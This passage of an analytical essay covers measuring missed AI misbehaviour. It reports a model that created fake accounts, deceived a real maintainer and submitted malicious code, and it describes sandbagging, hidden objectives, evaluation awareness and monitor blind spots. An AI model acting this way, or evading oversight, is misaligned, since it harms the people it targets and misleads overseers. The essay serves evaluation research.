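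The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, but some of the nine might have gone differently if an earlier agent had left nothing behind.

### What happened when UK AISI replayed it

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. When an agent's transcript gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model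 continue with simulated websites, so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the team observed. Adding another section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model attacked even when it could give the right answer about the maintainer.

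Järviniemi and colleagues then used the 100 new scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
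| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5's outputs mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. A score of zero can therefore reflect a lack of ability or opportunity.

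The scenario mattered a great deal here too. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios. But when Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident, starting with the attack already under way, all three models frequently continued it, even in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm a real person.

### Two explanations for the newer models' better behaviour

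Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the 100 scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed to the drop, while UK AISI says it can't rule out evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognised the test.

Only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). When the team asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test. The possibility came up unprompted much more often with the newer Anthropic models.

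A simple calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. Then

observed attack rate = 60% × share of tests it does not recognise

If recognising tests were the only reason for Opus 5's attack rate of 1 percent, the model would have to recognise about 98 percent of them. Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5 percent to reach its rate of 0.3 percent. If Opus 5 recognised only half the tests, its attack rate in the others would be 2 percent, still far below Mythos 5's. So unless the newer models recognised nearly every test, something else must have improved as well.

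Nearly perfect recognition of tests is possible. In a separate study of research sabotage, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't establish how often models recognise tests. In the replays, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack already in progress, which makes it hard to conclude that training gave them a general reluctance to attack.

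Recognising that an environment is simulated can also raise the measured rate, because a model may attack a victim it thinks is imaginary but leave a real person alone. This is the main difficulty in interpreting GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent, though attacking an outsider violated its instructions even in a simulation.

Evaluation awareness was already a problem in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. OpenAI's system card (a technical report on a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model recognised it was in an evaluation, according to extracts that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so the same two explanations apply to that result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which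 covers the previous model, states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that that model is reliable in other settings.

### Could testers be overcounting?

Selection can also make misbehaviour look more common or more sinister than it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI, criticises the evidence that AI models "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this evidence with research from the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. Some researchers believed, largely on the basis of striking anecdotes, that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

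Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers described models as having beliefs and desires without a good theory of what that meant, and they relied on individual transcripts, often without a control condition. If a model produces an alarming transcript in one of every 200 runs on average, a team that does 500 runs has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. Readers who see only that transcript can't tell that it was unusual.

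One reply is that a single genuine case is enough to show that something can happen, just as Stapel's case showed that a professor can supply his own students with invented data. The July incident is much stronger evidence of this kind than a staged scenario, because nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone and its targets were real. The replays also include some of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model knew, measured whether its behaviour changed, and ran the same scenarios on several models.

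But part of the critique still applies, because faulty instructions encouraged the misbehaviour in some runs by putting the intended route to the solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum. UK AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the incident, since the agent also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Still, a rate from difficult or impossible exercises, with the usual filters switched off, is no more representative than the rate of image problems in a field that auditors already distrusted.

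The objection about attributing human traits can also be raised against the claim that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for one. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model compared. But researchers compiling such a list already know that the maintainer was real, so they may be less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion. The comparison between models is more convincing because the same list applied to all of them. Whatever its cause, reasoning that wrongly presents an attack as acceptable can mislead a monitor that relies on it.

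### How far the comparison with science goes

Blatant cases dominate the record in both science and AI evaluations. An agent that creates several fake accounts, emails strangers and sends data through Tor has far more chances to attract attention than one that skips a tedious check and reports that the check passed. Fujii, who faked 172 papers, also had many chances to attract attention. The most serious published incidents are therefore a poor guide to typical misbehaviour.

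Correcting only the cases that testers catch can make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose an agent misbehaves conspicuously in 10 percent of runs and inconspicuously in 2 percent. If training removes nine tenths of the conspicuous misbehaviour and none of the rest, the total falls from 12 to 3 percent. A tester who sees only the conspicuous kind will record a tenfold drop when the true drop is fourfold. The inconspicuous kind will now make up two thirds of all misbehaviour, up from a sixth. Something similar happened in anaesthesia when authors whose manuscript had failed a statistical check submitted it to another journal with different data.

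AI testers have much better records than investigators of scientific fraud. Authors often told Simonsohn that their data no longer existed, whereas Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts, some of them months old. Testers can also rerun an incident with one detail changed. Fraud investigators can't test, for example, whether Stapel would still have invented data in 2004 if a colleague had asked to visit the school where he said he had collected it.

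However, a thousand runs of Mythos 5 all come from the same model, so they measure its behaviour in those scenarios precisely but provide little information about other models. A survey of 1,000 scientists, by contrast, samples 1,000 people with separate histories. The eight models in UK AISI's comparison come from only two companies, and several are successive versions from the same developer. A flaw in one model also reaches everyone who uses it. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000 and its users start a million runs a day, it misbehaves 1,000 times a day.

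New software can still expose an old faked image. But a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well, and then the transcript contains no misbehaviour for a better monitor to find later.

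## Can the rate of missed misbehaviour in AI evaluations be estimated?

Testers can estimate how much misbehaviour their monitors miss, as long as a careful reviewer would recognise it in a transcript. They can also train a fault into a model to see whether anyone finds it. The simplest method needs only a count of clean runs. Testers can learn more from the other methods, but these rest on stronger assumptions.

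### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 independent runs and flags none of them. If the model misbehaves at a rate of *p*, and the monitor catches every case, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model misbehaves in 0.3 percent of runs and the monitor catches every case, the chance of finding no cases in 1,000 runs is about 5 percent. Testers who find none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 percent. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of runs. If the monitor catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 0.6 percent.

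*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public tests of whether models give harmful answers. The largest test it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score puts an upper limit of 0.14 percent on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of a perfect score on a smaller test with 313 prompts. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5 percent, and about 3 million to do the same for a failure rate of one in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites engineering work from 1993 on the same problem of how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

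These calculations require independent runs. Running one scenario 1,000 times shows precisely how the model behaves in that scenario but reveals little about any other. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, applies to AI:

effective number of runs = runs ÷ (1 + *ρ* × (runs per scenario − 1))

Here *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same outcome). The table applies the formula to 1,000 clean runs, 50 from each of 20 scenarios.

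| *ρ* | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Testers can't measure *ρ* from a clean result, because every run had the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs, which gives the last row.

Developers do not always report enough for a reader to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. The rule of three can't be applied directly to any of these counts. If a developer reports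 a rate of 0 percent without the number of runs, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate.

Real conversations come closer to independent runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT use for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking, and found none. The rule of three would limit the rate of any one new kind to about 0.0004 percent. Their own limit is 0.00286 percent, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that their automated search might overlook anything that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

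They also assumed that the automated search never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. There is little evidence for this beyond one fairly common fault in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The same automated search would have found this "calculator hacking" before release.

### Reading the runs that the monitor passed

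A clean result does not show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, but reviewers can estimate this by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag.

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 160 of them as misbehaviour. The reviewers then read 500 of the other 9,800 runs, chosen at random, and find 3 cases. That gives

missed cases = 9,800 × 3 ÷ 500 = about 59

sensitivity = 160 ÷ (160 + 59) = 73%

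The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three cases. The 95 percent range runs from roughly 12 to 170 missed cases, so the monitor's sensitivity could be from 48 to 93 percent. The overall rate of misbehaviour is less uncertain, between 1.7 and 3.3 percent of runs, because reviewers have already confirmed 160 cases.

If the reviewers had found no misbehaviour in the 500 runs, the rule of three would still allow for it in up to 0.6 percent of the 9,800 unflagged runs, which is again about 59. If they read 5,000 runs and found 30 cases, the estimate would stay at 59 but the range would narrow to roughly 45 to 75.

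Most monitors give each run a score, so reviewers can save work by reading a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged runs had fairly high scores and 9,000 had low ones. The reviewers read 250 from each group and find ten cases of misbehaviour among the high-scoring runs and none among the low-scoring ones. They would estimate 32 missed cases in the high-scoring group, but there could be as many as 107 in the low-scoring group. Much of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring runs because there are so many of them.

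Testers more often review the runs that a monitor has flagged. In their study of research sabotage, Souly and colleagues read a subset of the flagged runs and found that every run they read was a false alarm. This shows that the monitor wrongly flagged some runs, but not whether it missed sabotage in others. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to calibrate the monitor against.

The method also assumes the reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only half of the misbehaviour they read, they read six cases but found only three, and the monitor missed about 118 cases instead of 59.

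### Faults that testers plant themselves

Testers know which faults they put into a model, even though they can't know in advance how many natural cases their runs contain. In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and another team has to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers had not intended, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

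AI auditors did worse at the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for inspecting a model's inner workings succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many copies raised this to 42 percent. Another agent, which wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named in advance, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. The two agents had different tasks, but the gap suggests that finding an unknown fault is much harder than checking for a known one. The second agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, which ordinary monitoring is also most likely to miss.

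Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by training 14 behaviours into 56 versions of one model, using four combinations of training methods. They also taught the models not to confess. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was correct.

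With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools for looking inside the model helped less. The training method mattered as much as the tools. Average success across the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

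At these detection rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has one. If the audit finds 58 percent of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 9.5 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance is still 16 percent.

False alarms are a serious problem in practice, as UK AISI learned when it ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which performed below their ability on at least one test. Three or four investigators had full copies of the models and a combined 160 working hours. They could change any input and examine the models' internal activity, but at first they could not train the models.

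They correctly classified one of the five models, a sandbagger. They also accused all three sound models, some of which had harmless oddities such as switching languages. They were confident that the other sandbagger was the only model fit for release.

The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. A model whose score jumps after training on one worked example may have been holding back. The training exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the sound models, but they lost confidence in their earlier correct accusation, so their score rose only to two out of five. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. This training sometimes improved sound models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

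Taylor and colleagues warn against deriving a detection rate from so few models and a single team of investigators. In each phase, the team caught one of two sandbagging models, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1 to 99 percent.

Even a precise detection rate would apply only to planted faults, and it isn't clear whether those are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted faults may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues say theirs could be harder, because a model trained directly to underperform may not write out any reasoning about it for a monitor to read. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which researchers faked data on request.

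Testers could partly check how much misbehaviour a monitor misses by planting faulty transcripts among ordinary ones and reading a random sample of unflagged runs. If the monitor catches 95 percent of the planted cases but the random sample indicates that it catches a much smaller share of real ones, the planted cases were too easy to detect.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Testers can apply capture-recapture to two monitors that read the same runs, but AI monitors often get the same cases wrong.

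*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges erred on about 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Someone who assumed independence and looked only at the judges' disagreements would have concluded that almost nothing had escaped all nine.

The formula for repeated runs also works for judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 0.39 × 8)). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

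Choosing judges from different model families does not reliably reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that pairs of judges from the same family shared more errors than other pairs on one set of questions, but slightly fewer on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The judges may have learned from similar data or applied their instructions too literally. The human raters who supplied the "correct" answers also sometimes disagreed with each other, so some shared errors may not have been the judges' fault.

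A monitor may also share blind spots with the model it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. A monitor could accept a bad excuse for breaking a rule if the same excuse would have convinced it in the model's place. This is a guess, since these four studies tested judges of ordinary answers, not monitors looking for misbehaviour.

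When monitors share blind spots, the estimate of missed cases is too low, as it is when sleuths look for the same traces. It can still be a rough minimum if every case on the lists is real. Testers can make the lists more independent by using different kinds of evidence. UK AISI's July incident was found through network traffic, which doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a transcript. But monitors that are too specialised would inflate the estimate, as specialised sleuths do.

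### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A model that fails once in a million conversations will almost certainly pass 1,000 tests, but it will fail every day if enough people use it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that produces a safe answer may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They calculated that probability for each prompt in a sample. The highest probability rises with the number of prompts, because a larger set is likely to include a riskier one.

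They found that the highest probability rises regularly with the number of prompts. If it is written as 10 to the power of −*k*, each tenfold increase in prompts reduces *k* by roughly the same proportion. In the table's invented example, *k* falls by a third each time. The testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

| Number of prompts | *k* | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
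|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. Forecasts this accurate can usually distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-5,000 risk.

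The forecasts rely on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when people start using a model in new ways.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of rare failures on individual prompts. Drawing thousands of answers to each prompt would work but would be slow. When they drew 10,000 answers per prompt from one small open model, the share of harmful requests it answered at least once rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent.

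Their faster method uses a deliberately less safe version of the model, which fails more often, and then corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = average of (harmful or not × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

A harmful answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that each harmful answer was 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Dividing the 10 percent harmful share by 1,000 gives a rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model.

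The method requires access to the model's internal settings and a judge that recognises harmful answers. Its estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the few examples in the sample get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If the sample contains no examples, the estimate leaves out that kind of failure.

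For failures that are less rare, testers can forecast from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the new model's release it measured how often they occurred in real use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later measurement. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mainly because the simulated conditions did not match real ones closely enough.

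Comparison with real use makes this method better tested than most, but it can't reveal cases the grader consistently misses, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the result. If the grader overlooks half of all cases both times, the forecast will match the result, but the true rate will be twice as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better for most of the rates that had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

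### Allowing for models that recognise a test

All these estimates describe how a model behaves in tests, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. For every group of traditional tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the runs, and it mistook 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

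One possible correction is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. Suppose a model mentions a test in 300 of 1,000 runs, and misbehaves in 3 of those (1 percent) and in 28 of the other 700 (4 percent). The overall rate is 3.1 percent, but 4 percent is probably a better estimate of the rate in real use.

That figure may still be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it silently recognised half of the 700 runs as tests and misbehaved in 1 percent of those, it must have misbehaved in 7 percent of the rest. Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could reliably recognise their tests when asked, but mentioned possible testing in only 12.7 percent of cases when it worked without written reasoning and 17.1 percent when it reasoned first.

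Sorting runs this way can also mislead because a model is more likely to mention a test when the scenario is extreme, and extreme scenarios may change its behaviour for other reasons. It is better to keep the scenario the same and vary only how much it seems like a test.

Researchers who tried to make models less likely to recognise tests got mixed results. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made coding tests more realistic by using real instructions, tools and code. Their score for how well test transcripts passed as real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate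 of cheating did not change significantly. Recognising a test may have little effect on this kind of cheating, or the improved tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

The result can also depend on how researchers change the model's impression of whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a marker more often when it seems to be in a test. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test deployed models. Two teams could therefore get different corrections for the same model because they worded one sentence differently.

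Using real conversations as tests avoids much of this difficulty. GPT-5.2 took the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues for tests about as rarely as it took real conversations for tests. But few ordinary conversations offer a model the chance to do something like sabotage safety research, so testers still need invented scenarios for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### Where all of these methods fail

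None of these methods can count misbehaviour that reviewers do not recognise. Suppose the 10,000 runs in the earlier example also include 300 in which the model deliberately did mediocre work that looks like an honest mistake. A random sample of 500 unflagged runs would contain about 15 of them, and the reviewers would pass them all. They would still estimate 59 missed cases when there were about 359. A second monitor would not help if it overlooked the same 300, and a forecast built from recognised failures would leave them out. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game showed that investigators can miss such behaviour, but an auditing game cannot measure how often it arises naturally.

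The methods also fail when people use a model in ways the tests did not cover. If 1 percent of real use is in a setting that no test included, and the model misbehaves in a tenth of it, the overall rate is 0.1 percent, which a million clean test runs would not reveal. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues used conversations that left out business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's coding tool, and they caution that their forecasts may not hold for models with substantially new abilities to act.

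*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related formal argument. If a model's behaviour depends on anything that tends to distinguish tests from real use, even an accidental feature such as how testers phrase their prompts, no finite number of tests can establish how it behaves outside them. Developers can repeat their measurements on real use, as Williams and colleagues do. This can reveal failures in settings the tests left out, but only after the model has reached users, and only if the grader recognises the failures.
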